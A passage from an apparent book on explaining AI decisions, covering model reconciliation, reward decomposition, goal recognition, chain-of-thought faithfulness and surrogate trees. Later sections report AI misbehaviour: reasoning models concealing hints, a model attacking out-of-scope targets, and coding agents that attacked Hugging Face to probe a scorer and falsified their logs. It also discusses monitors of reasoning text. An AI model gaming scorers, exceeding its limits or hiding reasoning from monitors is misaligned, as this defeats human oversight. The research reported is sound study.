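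In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve of the participants could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference, which the researchers hadn't expected. The researchers told the other ten to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. This shows that people can find such explanations. It doesn't show that they would choose to explain plans by marking map changes, because the researchers had shown everyone how to do so. Participants also agreed more strongly that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added written comparisons of route costs.

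In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best one or just one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly answered correctly. Some of them saw only corrections to the actions in the robot's plan. On some maps these corrections showed that the route would work but not that it was best, and people usually recognised this. The researchers analysed only the answers of people who had asked for an explanation, so the study does not show how well people judged the routes without one.

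The study also tested when people want an explanation, which the theory predicted less well. When a route was already optimal on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring may be the reason. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so giving up 5 points for an explanation made sense if it raised the chance of being right by about seven percentage points. But when a route was not optimal on their map, people didn't ask for an explanation in about 40 per cent of cases. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the limits of human inference. The theory assumes that people can work out the best plan in their own model, but many apparently hadn't noticed that a better route existed.

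### Acting as the person expects

A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by choosing an *explicable plan*, which reaches the goal and is optimal or nearly optimal in the person's model. The robot accepts a plan that is worse by its own model to avoid surprising the person.

Fetch can't do this because the three-step plan the person expects fails in the robot's model, and any plan that works has to include the step that looks unnecessary. In other cases, robots can combine the two approaches. Suppose the rescue robot has three routes, and its designers count each fact it has to explain as three minutes of travel (the figures are invented).

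| Route | Travel time | Facts to explain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 4 minutes | 2 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6 minutes | 1 | 9 |
| The one the commander expects | 16 minutes | 0 | 16 |

The compromise has the lowest total here. If explaining a fact added only one minute, the fastest route would be best, with a total of 6 compared with 7 and 16.

Acting as expected can also take extra effort every time the robot does a task, whereas a person may need an explanation only once. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on these methods, describes changing the surroundings as a third option. In one example, a restaurant robot takes a roundabout path because tables block the direct one, and customers can't see that the gaps are too narrow. Barriers across the gaps would make the path look sensible. The book's program produced a plan without barriers for a single delivery, but included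 them when the robot would repeat its deliveries over ten rounds. The calculation used a 10 per cent chance per round that people would stop caring about the odd path, which makes ten rounds equivalent to about 6.5 first-time surprises. The book also warns against pursuing explicability by itself, because a robot in a cage behaves exactly as everyone expects but never reaches its goals.

### "Why not that plan?"

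So far the person has, in effect, asked "why this plan?", and to answer, the robot has to rule out every alternative that has a lower cost in the person's model. If the person asks about one particular alternative, which researchers call a *foil*, the robot only has to show that its own plan works and has a lower cost than the foil.

Suppose the commander thinks that the north corridor and the south stairs would both be quicker than the robot's route, but both are blocked. The robot must mention both blockages to answer "Why this route?" but only the blocked corridor to answer "Why not the north corridor?", though the commander may then ask about the stairs. Winikoff's contrastive answers also focus on one alternative, but they are based only on the agent's goal tree, not on what the listener believes.

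*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) answers such questions without a model of the person. The user adds a restriction to the robot's model, the program plans again, and the user compares the two results. For instance, a user could forbid Fetch to tuck its arm and learn that no plan is then possible. This is convincing evidence that the tuck is necessary, but unlike the arm rule, it doesn't explain why. The user may also still prefer a different plan at the end of the process. Even if the user accepts a restricted plan, the same restriction may not give a satisfactory plan for another starting point or goal.

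### When the robot doesn't know the person's model

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's complete model. This is the method's most obvious weakness, because a correction based on a wrong guess about that model can miss the misunderstanding or, as with the torso rule, create a new one. The assumption is fairly safe in a rescue mission, where everyone starts with the same building plan, but much less safe when a stranger is watching Fetch.

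If the robot is unsure about a few specific facts in the person's model, it can look for a *conformant explanation*, a single set of changes that works for every model the person might have. With four uncertain facts, there are 16 such models. Instead of checking each one, Sreedharan and colleagues build two extreme models: a permissive one, in which actions have as few requirements and as many useful effects as possible, and a strict one, in which the reverse is true. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the strict one, it is optimal in all 16. In one test, this method took 292 seconds, while finding a separate explanation for each model took 936 seconds.

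A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. The robot can ask questions first ("did you know that this passage has collapsed?") and leave out whatever the answers make unnecessary. The conformant method can also produce one explanation for several listeners with different misunderstandings.

These methods still need a list of what the person might believe. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, drop that requirement and have the robot reach an explanation through dialogue, partly because people can change their minds without the robot knowing. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to infer the difference from the person's question. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it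 can't grasp the greenish cup, the program makes up to four checks:

1. whether the robot has any such object in its database;
2. whether the robot could in fact do what the user asked;
3. whether it has located the cup in the current scene;
4. whether an unmet precondition is blocking the action.

The answer comes from the first check that accounts for the problem. This method needs no written model of the user and can answer questions in ordinary language. But it loses the guarantee that the user can't think of a better plan, and it depends on the language model to match "greenish cup" to the object stored as "green_mug".

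### Satisfying and untrue

An explanation succeeds if it makes the plan optimal in the person's model, so a false explanation could succeed too. Fetch could falsely tell people that the floor is slippery and that it can cross only with its arm tucked. If they believed this, they would have no further questions about the plan. Only the separate rule that every change to the person's model must match the robot's model prevents such false explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this rule could deceive people on purpose, and they treat white lies by machines as a research topic with serious ethical problems.

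If a person's mistakes make the robot's plan look optimal, the rule requires no explanation, so the robot leaves the mistakes uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that uses people's ignorance to shorten its explanations could be lying by omission. With Fetch, this could be dangerous, because someone who has learned only the arm rule may later drive the robot by remote control with its arm tucked but its torso raised.

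A true explanation may still omit the fact that the plan depends on. Explaining the arm rule removes the person's surprise, but if engineers deleted that rule from Fetch's own model, tucking would still be part of an optimal plan. The robot would have to lower its torso anyway, and tucking does that as efficiently as crouching. Removing one rule at a time would make both rules look unimportant, a weakness that Kadem and Zheng describe in removal tests on neural networks.

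The robot's model can also be wrong about the world. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists a correct agent model among the method's standard assumptions. If a camera error leads a robot to record a closed drawer as open, an explanation that accurately reports its model will repeat the error. Besch and colleagues let the user correct the robot. If the robot reports that it can't open the drawer because it is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the program updates its record. This allows reconciliation in both directions, though a mistaken user could overwrite a correct record. It also works only for facts about the current scene, since teaching the robot a new object or skill often requires an expert.

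Some reasons for a plan may lie outside the robot's task. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) extend the method to include the goals of the agent's designers in explanations. A delivery robot might pass a particular shop because its maker wants customers to see it. A list of preconditions would not reveal that reason.

Baier and colleagues think model reconciliation would be useful for agents that learn by trial and error, but report that very little work has adapted it for this purpose. One difficulty is that a learned policy, unlike Fetch's planner, may have no written rules that a program could compare with a person's beliefs. Somebody would first have to derive a model with preconditions and effects from the policy's behaviour, and the explanation would be only as faithful as that model.

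## Learned goals and the stated reasoning of language models

The firefighter agent can report its goals because a programmer wrote them down, but an agent that learns by trial and error has no written list of goals. There are three ways to get a goal-based explanation of such an agent. Designers can keep several goals separate during training so that each appears in the agent's calculations. Observers can infer a goal from the agent's behaviour. If the agent is a language model, people can also read the reasons it writes before it acts.

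### Keeping the rewards separate

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a number called the reward after each action. Many agents use these rewards to learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues to act as usual. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If the estimate is 10 for attacking and 5 for defending, it attacks, but one number per action doesn't explain why attacking is expected to earn more.

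Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split that number up. Their agent learns a separate estimate, Q_c, for each kind of reward *c*, and still chooses by the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent in a strategy game has to choose between attacking an enemy fort and defending its own town (the figures are invented).

| Kind of reward | Attack the fort | Defend the town | Difference |
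|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the enemy | 70 | 20 | +50 |
| Damage to the town | −45 | −10 | −35 |
| Loss of its own units | −15 | −5 | −10 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **+5** |

The agent attacks because attacking is predicted to earn 50 more points from damaging the enemy, which outweighs 45 points of extra predicted losses. When there are many kinds of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that together exceed all the disadvantages, which here is the damage to the enemy alone.

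If a designer thinks the agent should have defended the town, the split also helps find the fault. The agent predicted heavy damage (−45), so the designer probably set the penalty too low. If the figure had been close to zero, the fault would have been in the prediction.

The agent adds up these numbers to make its choice, so the explanation is faithful to that step. But the numbers are usually estimates from a neural network, and the table doesn't explain why the estimated damage to the town is so high. The method also needs a designer who can divide the reward into meaningful kinds, and there is little to divide when the agent gets one point for winning and nothing otherwise.

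*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on 124 people with no training in AI. Everyone watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars for the separate rewards, another saw saliency maps of what the agent responded to, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. With about 31 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the bars alone. A longer account, published in 2020, adds that the combination was tiring to use. In some situations, the group with both was worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action.

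### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Goal recognition* means working out an agent's goal from its actions. It doesn't require access to the agent's internal workings, so it can be applied to both trained networks and people. A typical program starts with a list of possible goals and evaluates how well each one fits the observed actions.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto storage squares. Suppose an observer has seen two moves, and a box could be going to square A or square B. The probabilities below are invented.

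| Move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Left at the junction | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 3.00 |

The *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of the ratio (here to base 2), so the weights of separate moves can be added. If A and B were equally likely at the start, and each move counts as separate evidence, A is now ten times as likely as B (1.25 × 8), and almost all of the evidence comes from the left turn.

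*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to explain a goal-recognition program's guesses. To explain why it guessed that the player is heading for A, the program cites the observation with the highest weight, in this case the left turn. It can also explain why it did not guess B. The researchers based the design on 864 explanations that people gave of players' behaviour in Sokoban and the strategy game StarCraft.

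The program's explanations matched people's in more than 73 per cent of the Sokoban scenarios. In two further user studies, one on detecting illegal fishing, it did better than the methods Alshehri and colleagues compared it with. Because the program usually points to the same clues as people do, its answers are easy to follow. The goal it infers could still be wrong, since people and the program could make the same mistake. Strictly, the program explains its own guess and not the player's behaviour. It also chooses from a supplied list of goals, so it can't discover one that isn't on the list.

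A trained agent can easily have a goal that nobody thought of. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the right-hand end. Watching the agent in the original levels could not have shown which goal it had learned, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same behaviour there.

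### Whether an ascribed goal explains or only predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not mind if nothing inside the network corresponded to a desire for the coin. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics. The *design stance* relies on what each part is for, as when someone predicts from an alarm clock's settings when it will ring. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

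Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Predicting its moves by tracing the currents through its circuits or reading its code would take far too long. But someone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the top few. For Dennett, a system that people can predict well in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, held that beliefs must exist as real states underneath the behaviour, so an observer could predict the computer perfectly and still be wrong about what it believes.

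Zerilli uses Dennett's view to defend simplified explanations of neural networks. The claim is limited to supervised systems that make decisions about people, such as parole or loan decisions, and to whether someone can judge that a decision was justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation for this purpose often needs only to be short enough to grasp, which talk of beliefs and desires makes possible, and to predict what the system will do with new inputs.

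The argument is based on how people treat one another. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for its reasons, not for scans of the councillors' brains. Since the human brain is at least as hard to interpret as a neural network, Zerilli sees no general case for holding machines that take over human jobs to a stricter standard. For example, a well-known image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Saying that it "believes that snow means a wolf" is enough to show that its classifications were unjustified, without any account of its weights.

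Zerilli agrees that people can predict a system without understanding it. An explanation in terms of reasons is supposed to supply the understanding by compressing the behaviour into a form that means something to people. This is the weakest step in the argument, because compression makes an account easier to understand but doesn't make it true. "It wants the coin" was short and meaningful, but it turned out to be false on the first level where an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved differently.

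Zerilli could fairly reply that the coin explanation fails the second requirement, because it did not predict behaviour on new inputs. Much of the dispute then becomes a practical question of which inputs to try. An explanation that predicts behaviour well in familiar cases may fail in cases that matter more, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

Rudin and Zerilli still disagree about explanations that predict a system's scores well. Rudin objected to inferring that COMPAS uses race from a model that imitates its scores. Zerilli grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the system used age and criminal history instead, but still calls it valuable as long as it predicts the scores. Whether such an explanation is good enough depends on how the listener will use it. A campaigner who wants to know which groups get high scores would learn something true from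 it, but the lawyer for Daniel, the invented 19-year-old in the re-arrest example, could waste the hearing asking the court to remove a feature the system never had.

Zerilli accepts that people need to look beyond a system's reasons when it malfunctions or when they want to control or improve it. The defence also assumes that the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so their stated or inferred reasons can be taken in good faith. This assumption is reasonable for a network that scores loan applications, but it is much harder to justify for a language model that writes its own reasons.

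### The hint experiments

A language model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write long ones. The text often reads like a person thinking aloud, with goals, doubts and changes of plan. It seems to provide a readable list of reasons, which the trained game-player lacks, but those reasons may not have produced the answer.

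Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by planting a reason themselves.

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer, say B.
2. They asked the same question again with a hint that pointed to another option, say C.
3. If the model now answered C, they took the hint to have caused the change.
4. They checked whether the reasoning text mentioned relying on the hint.

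The disclosure rate is the share of changed answers for which the text mentions the hint. If hints change 60 answers and the text mentions the hint in 15 of those cases, the rate is 25 per cent. Models sometimes give a different answer when asked the same question twice, so the researchers also corrected for changes that would have happened by chance.

The researchers used six kinds of hint. Some were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer, or a visual pattern marking the right answers in earlier examples. Others suggested misconduct, such as a message giving the answer and saying it came from unauthorised access to a system. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. For the hints that suggested misconduct, the averages fell to 20 and 29 per cent. Disclosure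 rates were also lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. Often the reasoning reached the hinted answer by an argument that did not mention the hint.

The design works well for detecting omissions. The researchers know that the hint made a difference because they added it and saw the answer change, which is the same logic as an ablation. The design works less well for showing that an explanation is complete, because a text that mentions the hint could leave out something else and still pass the test.

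Later work suggests that the rates do not carry over from one model to another. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models came from nine families and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young concludes that faithfulness varies systematically with a model's architecture, its training and the type of hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the measured rate also depends on the classifier used. If a model's reasoning mentions that "the professor suggests C" and then argues for C on other grounds, a lenient classifier may count the hint as disclosed, while a strict one may not.

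*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways in which reasoning text can go wrong, and hints test only one of them.

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Hint tests look for this.
- The model may need to write the text in order to reach its answer, although the words don't describe the calculation they support. To detect this, researchers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether the answer gets worse in the way the words would lead one to expect.
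- The text may carry hidden information in its exact choice of words. Researchers can reword it without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording was doing work that no reader could see.

No single test detects all three, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a set of tests instead of one headline score.

### The case for reading the text anyway

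*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's reasoning text is still among the better sources of evidence about what the model is doing, even if the model leaves out the hint three times in four. It gives two reasons.

Difficult tasks force a language model to write down some of its reasoning. Most language models today use a design called the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. This limits how many steps of calculation the model can do in a row without writing anything. To do more, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person multiplying two six-digit numbers needs paper. If a harmful plan takes more steps than this limit allows, part of the plan should appear in the text.

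The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. This tendency could change, whereas the first reason depends on how the models work. Korbak and colleagues accept that the two reasons don't cover every case, since some harmful acts take little reasoning, and they call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile. Training that penalises particular content in the reasoning text can make the text less informative without changing the model's behaviour.

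Their first argument applies to the hint experiments. A model can copy an answer from a hint without calculating anything, so these experiments test models when they have the least need to write out their reasoning. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng made this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), and tested it with hints so complicated that a model had to work out what they meant. The written reasoning then nearly always showed the model doing so.

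That addresses much of the worry about harmful plans. It helps less in explaining why a model made a particular decision, because the deciding factor is often simple. A bank's model that rejects an applicant because of a surname would need no more calculation than a model that copies a hint.

### Measurements on models from 2026

The argument from difficulty weakens if models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and there is now good evidence that they can. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, which compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

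In the tests, a second model acts as a monitor and answers a question about what the first one did. Some of the tests resemble the hint experiments: the researchers change something in the task, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. One monitor sees only the reasoning text, another sees only the actions and final output, and a third sees everything. OpenAI scores each monitor on both its hits and its false alarms, with a measure that amounts to

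score = (share of real cases it flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of real cases and clears 90 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

Monitors that read only the reasoning text did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. Most of the difference arose because Astra writes shorter reasoning and more often writes almost none. The gap mostly closed when the two models wrote equally long texts, but it remained in two sets of tests, one on health questions and the other on destructive actions. In those tests, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Chen, Benton and colleagues found the same failure in far weaker models in 2025.

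The monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This was partly real progress, since Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. But in one test, where both models secretly put confidential figures into a document, the monitor scored higher on Astra because Astra hid the figures less well.

The decline in Astra has made the reasoning less informative, but a monitor with access to it still performed substantially better than one limited to actions. To explain why, OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly in a test. Its actions would look just like those of a model that found the test too hard.

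The system card also reports that Astra could still do far more than earlier models when the researchers prevented it from writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as before. Astra is also much better at controlling the content of its written reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign that it can hide the working for a hard problem inside innocent-looking text, so for now the risk seems to lie mostly in tasks that need little written reasoning.

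Results from other developers, which Davies and Bearman reviewed up to mid-October 2026, are less uniform. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. The companies use different tests and measures, so their results are hard to compare with one another or with the 2025 figures of 25 and 39 per cent.

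A model's stated reasoning can also include a consideration without showing how much it affected what the model did. In simulated security exercises, the AI Security Institute found that Astra often attacked targets outside the limits it had been given. In a sample chosen because such behaviour was likely, Astra considered those limits in its reasoning every time. It also frequently raised the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, which was true. If Astra attacked only because it suspected a simulation, it might stay within its limits when the targets are real. The institute did not know whether the suspicion had influenced the attacks or only accompanied them, and was running further experiments to find out.

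### A motive for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators faced the same question about a real attack. OpenAI was testing large numbers of AI agents on a set of computer-security tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research investigating how the agents had behaved and why. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is probably the most thorough attempt so far to explain trained agents' behaviour by their motives.

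METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the tests were scored, rather than to steal the answers. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they found a way to produce correct answers. They did not think it would work, because they believed an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer reached improperly.

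That belief was false. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The case illustrates why goal-based explanations include beliefs. Someone who knew only the agents' goal and the true scoring rules would find the attack pointless. Explaining it also requires knowing what the agents had wrongly concluded from a paper about the test.

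The first of three kinds of evidence for the motive is the agents' reasoning text. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and used AI to analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Reasons connected with the scorer appeared in the text of 97 agents, solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, a wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, and helping other agents in 21. When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how those attempts had been scored.

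The second kind is what the agents wrote to one another. Before the attack, much of what they posted on the board was about ways to fool or understand the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.

The third is the agents' behavior, which seems the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on taking anyone's word. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the scoring, which makes little sense for an agent that only wants a solution to its own task. Many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Interest in the attack also fell after it revealed nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weaker evidence because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about the same time.

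The agents were often frank about the ethics in their reasoning, too. They noted that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Korbak and colleagues hope a monitor will find statements like this, which would be hard to infer from a list of actions.

The evidence has weaknesses, most of which METR points out. Nobody had time to check the classification of the 100 agents carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and the same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. The falsifications that METR found were small trials, and the agents showed no sign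 of trying to alter their reasoning text. Even so, Zerilli's assumption of good faith cannot be applied to systems that falsify their own records.

Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and joined in the hope of finding something useful to share. Attributing a neat motive to such an agent may overstate how much of a plan it had. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they took up requests from strangers so readily. Malle would call this the causal history of their reasons. This history could matter more than the reasons to anyone trying to prevent another attack, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

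No experiment has tested whether the agents joined the attack to learn about the scorer. If they did, agents that already knew how the scoring worked should have been much less likely to join. Researchers could test this by running the same model again with the scoring rules in its instructions, but METR had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had restricted after the incident. The evidence for the motive is therefore the agreement between the agents' reasoning, messages and conduct. Such agreement would usually count as strong evidence of a human suspect's motive, and it is much stronger evidence than the agents' actions alone would provide.

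It also depended on the agents having written so much. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has stated that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity if one had been running. OpenAI now runs such monitors on all of Astra's work with tools, but Astra more often writes no reasoning for them to read.

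## Simple models fitted to imitate complex ones

Even when a network produces no reasons for its decisions, people can record its outputs for given inputs and fit a surrogate model to those records, as the engineers did with the campus robot's decision tree. The classic method for growing such trees is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). TREPAN treats the network as a black box, so it also works on other kinds of model.

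### How TREPAN grows a tree

An ordinary tree-learning program starts with a fixed set of examples and their correct answers. It finds the question that best separates the classes, divides the examples accordingly, and repeats this on each part. Each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next question. If every question halves its group, 300 patients are divided into groups of about 19 after four questions, and chance then strongly influences the choice of the fifth.

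TREPAN doesn't run out, because it is copying the network, and the network will classify any patient the program makes up.

1. It replaces the correct answers in the training examples with the network's answers.
2. It picks the end point of the tree where further questions could remove the most disagreement with the network.
3. If too few examples reach that end point, it generates more and has the network label them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000.
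4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's answers there, and tries to improve it by adding conditions.
5. It divides the examples and returns to step 2. It leaves an end point alone once it is confident that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer, and it stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

The score in step 2 is

score = (share of inputs that reach the end point) × (1 − fidelity there)

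Suppose 40 per cent of inputs reach one end point, where the tree agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. Another end point gets 10 per cent of inputs, but the tree agrees with the network on only half of them, so its score is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. TREPAN expands this second end point first.

The extra conditions in step 4 make an *m-of-n test*, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. A heart-disease tree might check whether a patient has at least two of chest pain, high cholesterol and high blood pressure. An ordinary tree would need several tests to do this. The format suits neural networks because their units also add up evidence from several inputs.

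The made-up examples in step 3 must fit the answers that lead to the end point. If the path requires patients over 60 with chest pain, every made-up patient is over 60 and has chest pain. TREPAN draws the remaining features at random, in the proportions found in the training data, but it draws each one separately, so it can produce combinations that hardly ever occur in real patients. The network's outputs for those combinations may be arbitrary, and the tree may use up questions copying them.

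### Accuracy and size

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where cells start to read a gene), recognising DNA that codes for protein, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. They limited the trees to 15 questions. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

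| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

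The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions, but this makes them look simpler than they are, because one m-of-n test can contain several conditions. If we count every condition separately, TREPAN's heart-disease tree had 20.8 conditions and C4.5's had 17.5. TREPAN's protein-coding tree was still far smaller, with 36 conditions compared with 155 for C4.5.

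C4.5 chooses one question at a time and never searches for the best whole tree. Newer programs that do search for it, like the ones in Rudin's work, might have closed some of the gap without using a network.

### What a fidelity figure guarantees

Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs in a two-class task, and a tree agrees with it on 950. On the 50 inputs where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The tree is right on 950 inputs if the network is wrong on all 50, and on 850 if the network is right on all 50, so its accuracy must lie between 85 and 95 per cent. In general, the two accuracies can't differ by more than 1 − fidelity, where fidelity is the share of inputs on which the models agree.

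This guarantee is useful when nobody knows the correct answers for new data, because fidelity can still be measured on that data. The guarantee covers only accuracy, and only on inputs like those used in the test.

The same arithmetic shows that one of Craven and Shavlik's trees followed its network only loosely. On promoters, the tree and network disagreed on 14.3 per cent of inputs, and the network was 3.0 points more accurate. So the network alone was right on about 8.7 per cent of inputs and the tree alone on about 5.7 per cent. The network was wrong on only 9.4 per cent of inputs, so the tree was right on most of the inputs that the network got wrong, whereas a close copy would have repeated those mistakes. Two models with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 80 per cent of inputs, so a fidelity of 85.7 per cent is not much evidence of copying. The heart-disease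 tree followed its network much more closely, agreeing with it on 94.1 per cent of inputs, compared with about 72 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated.

Average fidelity can also be high when the simple model fails on the cases people care about. If a network flags 2 per cent of payments as fraud, a tree that never flags anything has a fidelity of 98 per cent but explains none of the flags. One remedy is to report fidelity separately for each end point of the tree, as *ReasonX* (2026) does. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends marking the regions where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable.

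Perfect fidelity is sometimes possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that turns any random forest into a single tree with the same output for every possible input. Even the smallest such tree may be too large to read, however. Checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

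A simple model can imitate a complex one with high fidelity and still use different features. The campus robot's tree tested for wet ground, while the network responded to glare.

### Copying an agent's policy

Copying an agent is harder than copying a classifier, because each action affects which situations the agent faces next. A tree that makes one mistake in a game may end up in positions the network never reached, so the network's recorded games contain no examples of what to do there.

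An earlier method called DAGGER deals with this by letting the tree play. It records the positions that the tree reaches, labels each one with the action the network would have taken, adds them to the data and trains a new tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on this to create VIPER, which also takes into account how much a wrong action would cost. The weight of a situation s is

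weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the future reward the network predicts for the action it chooses, and min Q(s, a) is the future reward it predicts for the worst available action. The figures below are invented for a game of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball.

| Situation | Up | Stay | Down | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is moving away | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
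| The ball is about to pass above the paddle | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The network moves up in both situations, but the choice matters much only in the second. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to their weight, so the second situation is 40 times as likely to be drawn. A small tree can't copy every action, and this sampling makes it copy the important ones first.

Bastani and colleagues use a simple made-up task to show how badly plain fidelity can mislead. In a version with invented rewards, an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. A door just before the left-hand end leads to 300 points, and the right-hand end is worth 299.5. A policy of always going left agrees with the best policy at every step but one, yet it earns nothing because it walks past the door. A policy of always going right disagrees with the best policy at almost every step but earns 299.5.

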